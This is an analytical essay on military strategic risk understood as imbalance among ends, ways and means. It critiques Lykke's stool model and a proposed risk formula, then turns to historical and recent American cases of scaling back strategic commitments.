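# Strategic risk as imbalance among ends, ways and means, and the remedies for it

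## Lykke's three-legged stool and its terms

American military teaching divides a strategy into ends (the objectives), ways (the courses of action meant to achieve them) and means (the resources those actions consume). On this view, a strategy becomes risky when the parts do not fit one another, for instance when the aim is too large for the forces available. Arthur F. Lykke Jr., an artillery officer who taught at the US Army War College, drew the idea as a three-legged stool and labelled the angle at which an uneven stool leans "risk". The college prepares colonels and civilian officials for senior posts, so the drawing spread. Webb (2019), in *Rethinking Strategy*, a history of the model, follows its vocabulary through Army and joint doctrine manuals from 2010 to 2018, none of which credits Lykke. One of them, a joint note, finds "the same fundamental logic of ends, ways, and means" in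 every strategy.

Lykke joined the faculty in 1976, after the Army had passed him over for command as a colonel. His department head soon put him in charge of teaching military strategy and told him to publish a book on it. Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt (2020) describe what followed in *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part I)*, a War College podcast. Lykke spent about a year in the library and in the lecture hall, where he noticed that the visiting generals and admirals meant different things by "strategy". The Navy's speakers wanted a maritime strategy, which meant 600 ships, and a few weeks later a Marine general wanted ships for an amphibious one. The stool came to him in a dream, he said, and he got up at two in the morning to sketch it. The Army journal *Military Review* rejected his article in 1981, and it first appeared in 1982 in the course reader that Lykke edited. On 13 January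 1987 he briefed the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had opened hearings on national strategy, and heard witnesses from the other war colleges object to parts of the model. *Military Review* ran the article in May 1989 under the title "Defining Military Strategy", with the model shown as a Greek temple on the cover.

Webb argues that the model won acceptance because Lykke controlled the textbook, had become the Army's expert more or less by accident, and suited the circumstances of the 1980s, and that its soundness contributed little. In Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt (2020), *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part 2)*, Lykke answers his critics by pointing to his essay's original title, "Toward an Understanding of Military Strategy", and says he never meant the model as the final solution.

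### The three legs

Cerami and Holcomb (2001) reprinted that essay in the *U.S. Army War College Guide to Strategy*. It expresses the model as an equation, Strategy = Ends + Ways + Means, which Lykke traced to a remark by General Maxwell Taylor on a visit to the college in 1981. Webb searched the college's archives and found no record of the visit. The plus signs mean only that a strategy is incomplete without all three parts, since the parts can't be added numerically.

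Ends are objectives. Lykke's military examples include deterring aggression, protecting lines of communication, restoring lost territory and defeating an opponent. For a village school with a leaking roof, the end is a watertight roof before winter. Lykke wanted the objectives of armed forces to be military in nature and within their capabilities. He quoted the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who held that the political aim governs the military one, provided that policy does not demand the militarily impossible. The forces' capabilities therefore limit which ends a planner can sensibly set.

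Ways are courses of action, which the War College calls "concepts". Lykke's list includes forward defence, which keeps troops in or near the region they would have to defend, as well as shows of force, strategic reserves and collective security with allies. At the school, the way might be for parents to retile the roof themselves at weekends. Lykke warned against calling such a concept a strategy, because by itself it doesn't specify its purpose or the resources it will use.

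Ways are also the newest of the three terms. David Jablonsky, who also taught at the War College, remarks in *U.S. Army War College Guide to National Security Issues*, the collection Bartholomees (2012) edited, that the framework only reworks an older definition of strategy as the calculated relationship of ends and means. The added term is still useful, because the same end can call for very different quantities of means depending on how the planner pursues it. Lykke says that objectives and concepts together establish requirements for resources, and that the resources available influence the objectives and concepts in turn. The *requirement* is the quantity of means that a chosen way needs to reach a chosen end. Suppose the school has 200 square metres of roof and the parents can tile ten square metres in a weekend. Their way requires twenty weekends of labour. Hiring a roofing firm would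 take hardly any of the parents' weekends but much more of the school's money.

Means are the resources, which for Lykke are manpower, materiel, money, forces and logistics, together with whatever allies may contribute. The school's means are its parents, their free weekends, some ladders and a repair fund. Lykke knew that some readers would treat resources as support for a strategy rather than part of it. He answered them by citing Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who called the size of the forces a vital part of strategy. This matters for risk because, if means are one of the strategy's legs, a shortage is a defect in the plan that the planner has to answer for, rather than bad luck.

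People often confuse ends, ways and means. H. Richard Yarger, whose chapter in the same collection draws partly on his own notes from Lykke's lectures, offers some rules of thumb. An end takes a verb, as in "deter war". A way explains how the end will be achieved. A planner can test a supposed end by asking "in order to do what?" If there is a further answer, the supposed end is probably a way. Means take no verb and are usually things one can count. Diplomacy, for example, is a way of promoting regional stability, and diplomats are the means. A larger army is a means, but "use of a larger army" also implies a way to win.

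Some of the confusion comes from the structure of large organisations, where the way at one level often becomes the end at the level below. If a government chooses forward defence as its way of protecting an ally, keeping troops in that country becomes an end for the regional commander, who must then find his own ways and means. So a planner has to specify the level before saying which leg is short. A commander may have ample means for his task while the government has too few for the purpose that task is meant to serve.

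### The level stool and the tilted one

Lykke's dream consisted of two pictures. In the first, a stool stands level. Its seat is labeled "military strategy", its legs are objectives, concepts and resources, and an American eagle representing national security sits on top. (He later renamed the legs ends, ways and means because his father, a teacher, had always told him to keep things simple.) In the second, someone has sawn off part of the resources leg, so the stool leans and the eagle is in danger of falling.

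*Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, quotes Lykke as writing that if military resources do not match the concepts or commitments, "we may be in trouble". He adds, of the tilted stool, "The angle of tilt represents risk". This is an unusual use of "risk", which in ordinary speech and in most risk analysis means something bad that may happen, with a probability and a severity. Lykke uses it for how far ends, ways and means are out of proportion, which a planner could in principle judge from the strategy itself before anything has happened.

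The danger of an imbalance in the stool depends on when the strategy must be carried out. Lykke distinguished operational strategies, which rely on existing forces, from force-developmental strategies, which look years ahead and help planners decide what forces to build. Over the long range, he wrote, a mismatch between strategy and capabilities is usual and harmless, because planners can use it to identify what to acquire. In an operational strategy, on which contingency plans depend, the same mismatch "may be disastrous". A long-range strategy can become an operational one as time passes, even if the missing capabilities have not yet been acquired.

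Lykke's image of the stool has lasted. Mark Duckenfield, who chaired Lykke's old department in 2020, said that graduating students like to give their instructors three-legged stools, and that many of the stools around the offices were uneven.

### From a tilt to a gap

Yarger turned the stool into a verbal definition. Risk, he writes, explains "the gap between what is to be achieved and the concepts and resources available". His wording separates the end from the ways and means, but a mismatch can occur between any two of the three, and *gap* is a convenient name for any of these mismatches.

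In Yarger's account, a planner who finds a gap has four options: add resources, use a different concept, change the objective, or accept the risk. Suppose the school has twelve weekends left before winter and the parents need twenty.

- It can add means, by recruiting a second team of parents.
- It can change the way, and lay large metal sheets, which go up faster than tiles.
- It can scale back the end, and cover only the 120 square metres above the classrooms this year.
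- It can start tiling anyway and hope that winter comes late.

Adding means, changing the way and scaling back the end are *remedies* because each alters a leg of the stool to close the gap. *Accepting the gap* leaves all three legs as they are. The school goes ahead with a mismatch it knows about, and the roof may still be open when it snows.

Real planners mix these options. Cerami and Holcomb include a chapter by James Holcomb on the 1999 war over Kosovo, which the United States fought from the air while its declared strategy required it to be able to win two major wars, in distant regions, at nearly the same time. The Air Force's effort in Kosovo amounted to a major war. In a readiness review, the Joint Staff considered what would happen if war also broke out in Korea. It rated the risk of not prevailing there as "moderate", meaning a longer wait before a counter-offensive and probably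 more casualties in the meantime, and the risk in a further major war as "high". The Pentagon closed part of the gap by moving some units in Northeast Asia and putting others on shorter notice, which Holcomb counts as an adjustment of ways and means. It accepted the remaining risk and left the end, the two-war standard, unchanged, although it conceded in a report to Congress that US forces could not have kept up the Kosovo campaign and fought two major wars at once.

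### Suitability, feasibility and acceptability

To locate a gap, Yarger uses three tests from Henry Eccles, a rear admiral who taught for many years at the Naval War College. Yarger attaches each test to one or two of the legs, but each also compares two things, so the tests can naturally be read as checks on the three possible pairs of legs.

Suitability means that the ways, if carried out successfully, would produce the ends the planner wants. If the damp in the classrooms rises from the ground, the walls will stay wet even if the parents tile the roof perfectly. Yarger's phrasing can also cover whether reaching the objective would serve the larger purpose behind it.

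A plan is feasible if the planner can carry out the action (the ways) with what is available (the means). The parents' plan is not feasible, even if it is suitable, because it requires twenty weekends of work and only twelve are available.

A strategy is acceptable if its ends are important enough to justify what the means require giving up. The school could perhaps pay a roofing firm by dismissing a teacher. That plan is suitable and feasible, but most parents would refuse it.

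Unlike the drawing, the tests distinguish between kinds of imbalance. A stool leans whichever legs are mismatched, and because Lykke drew the resources leg as the short one, the picture draws attention to a shortage of means. Yet a strategy can have all the resources it requires and still fail on suitability, because its way does not lead to its end. More money would then pay for more of the wrong activity, so planners have to choose a remedy based on which test the plan failed.

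Yarger's chapter also contains a second idea of risk, which fits awkwardly with the idea of risk as a gap among ends, ways and means. He holds that every strategy carries some risk, because no planner has enough resources or a clever enough concept to guarantee success against competitors. The best a strategy can offer is "a favorable balance against failure". If he is right, closing the gap removes only the risk that came from the mismatch, and a balanced strategy can still fail.

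The other question is which of the four options planners choose. Yarger lists them without ranking them. Scaling back the end disappoints whoever set it, and new means have to come out of somebody's budget, but accepting the gap requires no sacrifice on the day of the decision.

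## How the imbalance is measured

To choose a remedy or decide to accept the gap, a planner needs some idea of its size. Lykke labelled the angle of his stool but gave it no unit, and no value at which the eagle falls off. *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning* calls his concept "underdeveloped" and "of little practical use to staff planners". It proposes names for the different gaps, a formula that adds the gaps together, and a score sheet, though the names are more convincing than the arithmetic.

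### Aspirational, design and menu risk

The author compares ends, ways and means in pairs. A mismatch between ends and means is "aspirational risk", since the commander aspires to more than his resources will support. Examples include Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro, the Japanese realised that they "could not win a prolonged war" and that any war would probably last several years.

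"Design risk" is a mismatch between ends and ways. In its second war with Sparta, Athens stayed behind its walls and sent its navy to raid the Spartan coast, hoping that Sparta would lose patience and make peace. The author, drawing on the historian Donald Kagan, argues that Athens could win only by defeating Sparta on land. If so, more ships and raids would not have made the plan work.

A mismatch between ways and means is called "menu risk", after a diner who orders a dish he can't pay for. After the First World War, for example, France sought security through a network of alliances. Its promises to those allies required an army that could attack Germany, but by 1930 France could no longer do so.

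Two of these names match Yarger's tests, since a design gap is a failure of suitability and a menu gap is a failure of feasibility. Real cases are harder to sort. One could equally class interwar France as aspirational risk, because it wanted to preserve the whole European settlement with an army too small to do so. The label depends on whether a different way would have given France the same security with fewer resources. The author also lists Britain's 1982 Falklands campaign as aspirational over-reach, but Britain won that war, so a gap does not always lead to failure.

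The author has two more terms for the size of an imbalance. A "strategic wobble" is one in which policy shifts about but the strategy survives, and a "strategic collapse" is one that the strategy does not survive. A planner would need a number to tell how close a strategy is to collapse.

### The formula and its assumptions

The author writes total strategic risk as the Greek letter theta:

Θ = |E − M| + |E − W| + |W − M|

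E, W and M stand for the ends, ways and means of a strategy. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not which number is larger. When all three are equal, Θ is zero and the stool is level.

An endnote sets out four assumptions: the three gaps add up to the total, they have no important effects on one another, they carry equal weight, and a surplus counts for as much as a shortage of the same size. The author takes the adding and the equal weighting from Lykke's equation. But that equation adds up the parts of a strategy, which does not justify adding up the mismatches between them or weighting them equally. Webb points out that Lykke used two models, a sum and a balance, without explaining how they differ.

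The assumption that fails most plainly is that the gaps don't affect one another. The largest gap always equals the sum of the other two. For example, if E = 8, W = 6 and M = 3, the gap between ends and ways is 2, the gap between ways and means is 3, and the gap between ends and means is 5, so Θ = 10. The author allows that the gaps might vary together, but expects any such effect to be secondary.

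The same thing happens with any three numbers. Call them largest, middle and smallest. The formula adds (largest − smallest), (largest − middle) and (middle − smallest). The middle number appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and what remains is twice the difference between the largest and the smallest. Here is the same strategy with different ways:

| Ways (W) | Ends–ways gap | Ways–means gap | Ends–means gap | Θ |
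|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Between 3 and 8, changing the way only shifts the imbalance between menu risk and design risk. If the old way lay outside that range, as in the top row, a new one lowers the total, Θ, but never below 10. Reducing it further requires bringing the ends and means closer together. Under this formula, therefore, changing the ways, one of the standard remedies, can never close a gap between ends and means.

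That can't be right, and it contradicts the article's own advice, which is to reduce both design risk and menu risk by altering the course of action. The article cites Israel as a country that does this. Israel has a small population and relies on reservists, so a long mobilisation would paralyse its economy. Its planners have therefore chosen ways of fighting that keep wars short and rely more on equipment than on soldiers. These choices reduced what a war would require without shrinking the country's ends or enlarging its population, and the formula doesn't account for that reduction.

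Weighting the gaps unequally doesn't fix the measure. If the gap between ends and ways counts double, the example scores 10 with W at 8, 12 with W at 6 and 15 with W at 3, so the best way always matches the ends exactly, however far it exceeds the means. If the gap between ways and means counts double instead, the best way matches the means, however little it does for the ends. The weights therefore determine the recommendation, and the article contains no method for setting them.

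### The missing common scale

A more basic difficulty is that ends, ways and means have no common unit. Three ships can be subtracted from eight ships, but an end is a state of affairs, a way is a method, and means are people, money and things. In *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End*, Elkus (2014) compares Lykke's equation with Einstein's, which gives the energy content of an object, and observes that nobody can calculate the "strategy content" of a strategy by adding up terms so much less well defined than mass.

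A staff officer rating each leg from 1 to 10 might give a campaign 8 for ambition, 6 for the boldness of its plan and 3 for its resources. Such ratings only put things in order. An 8 is more ambitious than a 6, but nobody can say by how much, and there is no basis for treating an 8 for ambition as equal to an 8 for resources. If a colleague who knows the campaign equally well prefers 9, 6 and 5, Θ falls from 10 to 8 without any change in the forces or the plan. The article includes no calculation of Θ for any of its historical cases.

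Money looks more promising as a measure because means and courses of action both have prices. But an end has a price only after somebody has chosen a way of reaching it. Nobody can estimate the cost of protecting the ports, for example, without knowing whether ships, mines or shore guns will protect them. The way therefore converts an end into a demand for means, and isn't a third quantity to compare with the other two. Lykke's remark that objectives and concepts together establish requirements implies this, and it leads to a simpler comparison in which everything is measured in units of means.

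### Ten ports and twenty-four ships

Suppose a navy has to protect 10 ports against raiders. It plans to keep 4 ships on patrol at each port, and it has 24 ships. (The example is invented.)

- The end is 10 protected ports.
- The way needs 4 ships per port.
- The requirement is 10 × 4 = 40 ships.
- The means are 24 ships.
- The gap is 40 − 24 = 16 ships.

Ends, ways and means now all affect the answer. If the navy found a patrol pattern that protected a port equally well with 3 ships, the requirement would drop to 30 ships and the gap to 6. Under the formula for Θ, such an improvement made no difference as long as the ways lay between the ends and the means.

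The example also helps with the French puzzle. Whether 24 ships are too few for ten ports depends on how many ships each port needs, so one cannot measure the gap between ends and means without specifying a way. If another known pattern would protect all ten ports with 24 ships, the navy has chosen a way that needs too many ships, and its problem is menu risk. If no known way would protect them with 24 ships, the problem is aspirational.

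A contributor to The Strategy Bridge, an online journal, treats a real shortage of warships in much the same way, as "a simple math problem". Either the strategy gets enough ships of the right type or its scope must shrink, and hesitating over both amounts to deciding to accept the risk. Anyone who offers only these two solutions treats the middle number, the 4 ships per port, as fixed.

The 4 is less reliable than the other figures. The navy can count its ports and ships, but it has to estimate from exercises or earlier raids how many ships will keep a raider out. Sometimes there is no such evidence, and any figure for the requirement would be a guess. At the Senate hearing where Lykke presented his model in 1987, Colonel Denis Drew of the Air Force gave the example of nuclear war, where strategists have a "lack of empirical data on which to base strategy decisions". Other ends, such as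 "deter war", don't divide into units, so a planner who multiplies them by a number of ships has made the number up.

A gap of 16 ships is also not a risk in the everyday sense. A contributor to the online magazine War on the Rocks complains that the national security world has too often used "risk" in an "ill-defined and misleading" way, and using the word for a number of ships is a fair example.

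### When there are ships to spare

If the same navy has 50 ships, it has 10 more than the 40 it needs. Because the formula for Θ ignores the direction of a difference, a surplus adds as much risk as an equal shortage. The author intends this result and calls the condition "under-reach". The French general André Beaufre described it as "ends moderate, means large", and applied the phrase to American nuclear deterrence in the Cold War, which had abundant means and aimed only at national survival. The author adds the invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989 as examples.

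American forces won both of those quickly, so it is hard to see what the surplus put at risk. The author's answer is mission creep, the tendency of ends to grow until they use up the available means. The defence analyst Adam Siegel describes how forces on the spot take on extra tasks that no political leader has decided on. That does happen, but the harm comes from the larger ends. If the navy with 50 ships is persuaded to protect 5 more ports, it needs 60 ships and is 10 short. Until then, its spare ships use up crews and fuel, but they also cover for vessels under repair and for raids heavier than anyone expected. A planner who counts the spare ships as risk would scrap them to restore the balance.

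Elsewhere in the article, the author drops the idea. Planners are instead to identify menu risk with a grid, adapted from the business professor Heinz Weihrich, that compares the means available with the resources the chosen way demands. Where means are high and demand is low, the planner "faces no menu risk", although the formula would put the menu gap at its widest. Where both are high, the formula would give almost no gap, but the author warns of menu risk to come, citing the Western Front of the First World War, where each side could win only by exhausting the other first. The danger is clear where means are low and demand is high, as in Germany's Ardennes offensive of December 1944, when the attackers could not replace their losses. The grid is a rough form of the ports calculation, with "high" and "low" in place of 40 and 24, and it is a better guide than Θ.

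### The score sheet

The author's other instrument needs no values for E, W or M. The planner lists things that might narrow the gap between ends and means. The objectives might shrink, take longer, arrive in phases or partly wait. Resources might come from other programmes, from existing allies, from new ones or from emergency stocks. The planner gives each item 1 if it is likely, −1 if it is unlikely and 0 if it is uncertain, and adds up the points. With ten items the total runs from −10 to 10:

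| Total | Aspirational risk |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | almost non-existent |
| 3 to 6 | low |
| −2 to 2 | moderate |
| −3 to −6 | high |
| −7 to −10 | dangerous |

Similar sheets for design and menu risk use other items, such as whether people will see the course of action as legitimate or whether technology can replace personnel.

The total does not reflect the size of the gap. A navy that lacks 16 ships gets the same score as one that lacks 2 if their prospects of help are the same. An ally who will probably send ships earns one point, whether it would send 16 or 1. A single decision can also earn several points, because a government that agrees to wait a year makes it likely that its objectives will take longer, be met in phases and be partly postponed.

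The minus points are also odd, because an unlikely item doesn't widen the gap. If no new ally joins the navy with 24 ships, it still has 24 ships and still lacks 16. The author, however, reasons that an unlikely item means more resources required or fewer available, and so a wider gap. The zeros cause a different problem, because a planner who has no idea about any of the ten items scores 0, or "moderate", the same as one who is confident of five and has ruled out the other five. The first planner ought to find out more, while the second can start work on five remedies.

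The sheet records how many remedies look available, which is useful to know. A staff that went through the list would have considered each remedy before accepting the gap. But it would do better to keep the list and discard the total. A navy can score a full 10 while still missing all sixteen ships, because every promise of help is likely to be kept but none has been yet.

### Whether a balanced strategy works

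Webb argues that the purpose of a strategy is to obtain an objective, not to stay level like the stool. Internal balance may be desirable, he writes, but it "does not necessarily guarantee the strategy will achieve the objective required". This objection would apply even to a perfect measure of balance. He also worries that planners who learn strategy from the stool will focus on balance and lose sight of the goal.

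The formula happens to illustrate his point. If ends, ways and means are all zero, Θ is also zero, so a strategy with no goals, actions or resources counts as perfectly balanced. The same objection applies to the ports example. If the navy gets its 40 ships and stations 4 at every port, the gap is zero. But the raiders could then leave the ports alone and sink merchant ships on the open sea, which would still stop the country's trade.

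Webb goes further and blames the model for part of the American military's trouble, from Somalia to Iraq, in turning battlefield success into lasting results. His evidence for this is thin, because his thesis covers 1982 to 1989 and he acknowledges that he did not look closely at later years. But the logical objection doesn't depend on the history. Elkus notes its counterpart, that a strategist can balance ends, ways and means "in a catastrophically bad fashion" and still survive because the opponent has balanced his even worse.

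Lykke's defenders usually argue that he never meant anyone to calculate with his equation. Elkus writes that Lykke offered its elements as "questions to be asked rather than variables to be plugged in". One of Lykke's own slides for the Senate gives this view some support. It quoted General Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, to the effect that strategy covers what to do, how to do it and what to do it with.

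Many of his readers still took it as a formula. A strategist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point recalls showing a draft strategy to a senior officer, who was disappointed and wanted the "ends, ways, means analysis" explained more clearly. The strategist grudgingly added the formula because the officer outranked him. Antulio Echevarria, whom Elkus quotes at length, says strategists call their work an art but treat it as a balanced equation, so that whenever a variable changes they "merely rebalance" by scaling down the ends, increasing the means or bringing in new ways.

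If the stool is a set of questions, the problem with Θ doesn't count against Lykke. How far this defence also meets Webb's objection depends on what a planner means by asking whether the ways fit the ends. If the planner only checks that the paragraphs of the plan agree with one another, Webb is right, and a plan with a level stool can still fail in a way that anyone could have foreseen. A planner who asks whether 4 ships at each of 10 ports would keep the country's trade moving will think of the merchant ships before the raiders find them, and Webb's objection is then only that the planner's answer may be wrong.

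The drawback of this defence is that asking questions does not measure how far the stool tilts. A planner who uses the stool in this way can report that a strategy is 16 ships short, or that its patrols are in the wrong place. But the planner has no way to add those two findings together, or to rank a strategy that lacks ships against one whose ships are guarding the wrong thing.

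## Scaling back the ends

The navy that has 24 ships and needs 40 can close its gap by promising to protect fewer ports. At 4 ships per port, it can protect 6 of the 10 ports and give up the other 4. This requires no new ships or better patrols, and a minister could announce it immediately. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Doctrine Note 1-18, Strategy* (2018), advise that when risk, cost or a lack of means rules out the desired ends, those ends must be "changed, limited, or delayed".

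Protecting only six of the ten ports brings the plan within the navy's means, but if each port handles a tenth of the country's trade, it leaves 40 per cent of that trade exposed. The navy can reduce the loss by giving up the four smallest ports, and some merchants will send their cargo through the protected ones. The people who live in the unprotected ports don't have that option. The new plan also uses every ship, which leaves none to cover for a vessel under repair.

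### Four kinds of reduction

A planner can reduce an end in four ways: drop some objectives (as the navy does here), lower the standard, pursue the objectives in sequence, or allow more time. *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning* gives historical examples of such reductions, though some are less encouraging than its author suggests.

A planner has to rank objectives before deciding which to drop. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rank national interests by what a country is willing to do for them. Vital interests, such as the security of its territory, are worth dying for. Important ones, such as secure alliances, are worth fighting for, and peripheral ones are worth only spending money on. A planner using this ranking would drop the peripheral interests first.

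Lowering the standard keeps every objective but settles for less of each. The navy could station two ships at each of the ten ports, 20 in all. They might give warning of a raid and slow it, but a strong raider would get through at any port. The article's example is the Paris peace agreement of 1973, in which the United States accepted a less comprehensive settlement with North Vietnam than it had first sought. The lower standard suited American resources, but South Vietnam fell two years later.

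Pursuing objectives in sequence works when reaching one of them frees forces for the next. American forces crossed the Pacific island by island in the Second World War, and holding an island took far fewer troops than capturing it. Sequencing doesn't help a navy that has ten ports to protect and ships for only six, because each port needs its 4 ships for as long as there are raiders at sea. A planner who postpones an objective may also misuse the forces this frees. Hitler's decision to put off invading Britain released aircraft and troops for the Balkans and Russia, and the article counts this as a reduction in risk, yet it also lists the invasion of Russia among its examples of over-reach.

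Allowing more time helps when the work accumulates. If the village school can wait until spring, the parents will have their twenty weekends, and the tiles they lay in autumn will still be there in March, although the classrooms will be wet all winter. Protection doesn't accumulate, since a patrol that guarded a port last year doesn't protect it today. A later deadline therefore helps the navy only if someone is building ships in the meantime.

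### The Persian Gulf commitment

Governments often add ends faster than they remove them. On 23 January 1980, after the fall of the Shah of Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter told Congress that the United States would regard any outside attempt to control the Persian Gulf as an assault on its vital interests. He said the country would repel such an assault "by any means necessary, including military force", as quoted in a Cato Institute critique. The Joint Chiefs were then under intense pressure to find effective means of projecting power into such a distant region.

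The Pentagon responded with the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force, the direct predecessor of today's Central Command. In his monograph on its creation, Henrik Bliddal shows the military adapting to the Gulf by reorganising its command arrangements. A new headquarters can make better use of existing divisions and ships, but it doesn't add any. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record subtitled his 1984 book *Revising U.S. military strategy* "tailoring means to ends". Most planners would prefer that order, settling the aim first and then finding the forces to suit it, whereas scaling back the ends means fitting the aim to the forces available.

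No later administration has found the Gulf commitment easy to give up. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) says the days when the Middle East dominated American foreign policy are "thankfully over", but the same chapter says America will "always" have core interests in keeping Gulf energy out of an enemy's hands and the Strait of Hormuz open. The strategy lowers the region's priority but keeps much of the end that Carter set.

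### Win-hold-win

In 1993 the Clinton administration came close to reducing a major military end openly, and the proposal survived for less than a month after the press reported it. Since 1990 the United States had kept a "base force" large enough to win two regional wars at once, for instance in the Persian Gulf and Korea. President Clinton planned to cut Pentagon spending by 21 per cent through fiscal 1997, and the base force did not fit that budget. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worked out smaller forces for smaller aims, whose figures appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Limit Its Wars to One at a Time* (1993):

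| Aim | Divisions | Aircraft carriers | Tactical air wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win two wars at once | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Win one, hold the second enemy, then win there too | 10 | 10 | 20, plus 100 bombers |
| Win one war | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Dropping half the objectives doesn't necessarily save half the means. Halving the number of planned wars saved only a third of the force. In the ports example, each abandoned port frees 4 ships, but a country needs some forces, such as carriers on patrol abroad, however many wars it plans to fight.

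Officials favoured the middle row, which they called "win-hold-win". Air power and some ground troops would contain the second enemy until the main force had defeated the first. They argued that it was better to reduce the number of wars the military had to win at once than to give a smaller force the same task. They also said the United States could meet all its existing commitments because it would still win the second war later. The plan scaled back the ends by having the military win the wars in sequence, and it would meet those commitments only if the second ally could withstand the delay.

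Critics said the plan to scale back the two-war aim would overburden the troops and all but invite an attack on one ally while American forces were defending another. South Korea, which looked likely to be the ally left exposed, sent a high-level envoy to Washington to stop the plan. The service chiefs also put up considerable resistance, according to *Clinton defies military over defence rethink* (Cornwell, 1993). On 24 June 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin rejected the plan and kept the two-war aim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aspin Backs Capability for 2 Wars at a Time* (1993).

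Aspin returned to the two-war aim without restoring the means for it. The Joint Staff had calculated that two wars required 12 active Army divisions, 12 carriers and the equivalent of 24 fighter wings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Win-Hold-Win* recalls that Aspin had originally turned to win-hold-win because a force of that size would not permit the planned budget cut. On 1 September he announced a plan to fight two major regional conflicts while the armed forces shrank from 1.4 million people to 1.2 million by 1999 (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The official wording became "nearly simultaneously", which again allowed a little sequencing. Ike Skelton, a Democratic congressman, said that the plan failed "simple, third-grade arithmetic" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine), and he doubted that the force could respond quickly even to one war. Within a year experts of all persuasions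 were deriding the review, some of them because they thought the two-war aim itself was a relic of the Cold War. The aim was still official policy during the Kosovo campaign of 1999.

### Narrowing commitments in 2025 and 2026

The two latest American strategies treat narrower ends as a principle. The White House dismisses the strategies published since the Cold War as "laundry lists of wishes" and warns that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". It names five core interests abroad. Allies are to take primary responsibility for their own regions, and American forces are to move away from theatres that matter less than they used to. It rejects nation-building wars and any long-term American presence in Africa.

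Other passages enlarge the ends. They commit the United States to stopping outside powers from owning strategically vital assets anywhere in the Western Hemisphere, and to building a military able to deny aggression anywhere along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off the Chinese coast that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. According to the section on national goals, "No adversary or danger should be able to hold America at risk", a standard that no quantity of means would meet. The instructions for the regions are shorter than in earlier strategies, but it is hard to tell whether the total requirement has fallen.

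The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), published in January, uses Lykke's vocabulary when it says that a strategy must "practically correlate ends, ways, and means in a realistic fashion". It ranks defending the homeland first and deterring China second. Under the strategy, allies in Europe and other theatres will lead against threats that are more severe for them than for the United States, with "critical but more limited support" from Washington. It says that South Korea, whose envoy had helped to defeat win-hold-win, is now "capable of taking primary responsibility" for deterring the North, a passage quoted in Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026).

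Mark Cancian and Chris Park, in CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, conclude that the Pentagon has kept the idea of two simultaneous conflicts and passed the second one to its allies. The alliance as a whole still has the same end, even if Washington appears to have dropped an objective, and the means have to come from other countries' budgets. NATO members have pledged to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related security, which would close the gap if they did it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports two objections from an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank: the strategy doesn't specify what happens if allies fall short, and the Pentagon ranks threats but still implies it can deal with the high and low priorities together. The Stimson Center does credit the strategy with acknowledging that the United States can't manage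 concurrent conflicts alone.

Cancian and Park also ask why a strategy that hands so many missions to allies should need a larger defence budget, which President Trump wanted to be $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027. Part of the answer may be that new ends have used up the resources freed by scaling back old ones. By December 2025 the United States had sent 11,000 troops to the Caribbean region, about eight times the usual number. Outside estimates of the cost of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, range from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over two decades.

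### What happened to powers that retrenched

In *Graceful Decline?*, the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011) studied great powers in relative decline. They ranked the great powers by share of economic output and counted a case whenever one lost a place in the ranking for five years or more, which gave them 18 cases since 1870. They then looked for *retrenchment*, in which a state pulls back its commitments because its relative power has fallen.

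*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the authors' own summary from the Belfer Center, reports that between 11 and 15 of the 18 states retrenched. Six of the 15 later regained their former rank, and none of the states that failed to retrench did. This is weak evidence that retrenchment helps, because if 15 states retrenched, only 3 did not. If retrenchment made no difference and every declining state had a 40 per cent chance of recovery, the chance that none of the three recovered would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The result could therefore reflect either a real benefit from retrenchment or luck.

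The typical retreat was also mild. Over five years, the average declining state still increased its military spending by 2.2 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the others. Its military personnel fell by 0.8 per cent, while theirs rose by 2.1 per cent. States in steep decline signed about twice as many new alliance agreements as the average great power. Retrenchment in this sense combines smaller ends, slower growth in means and help from allies, so the study can't isolate the effect of scaling back the ends.

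Critics have concentrated on how MacDonald and Parent chose their cases. By the time of their book, *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), the list had shrunk to 16 and did not include the United States or China as declining powers. The historian Philip Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, finds this hard to accept. He argues that a ranking by GDP misses the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, when tens of millions of Chinese starved, and America's troubles in the 1970s. He would have chosen as cases the moments when a great power seriously debated its own decline, since governments act on what they believe about their position. MacDonald and Parent reply that GDP is an objective measure and that the alternatives do not work across different periods and countries.

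The omitted cases don't all support the same conclusion. During the Great Leap Forward, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the Cultural Revolution weakened it again, China sought better relations with the United States, which Zelikow regards as a definite strategy of retrenchment. He still accepts the book's main argument and expects that a list of cases three times as long would support it.

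### Whether retreat invites a challenge

Critics of win-hold-win feared that a smaller promise would encourage others to attack. Aspin repeated their concern in September 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Aspin Sketches ‘Two-Conflict’ Battle Strategy* reported that, if American forces were fighting in one region, he did not want a second aggressor "to be tempted to launch an attack somewhere else".

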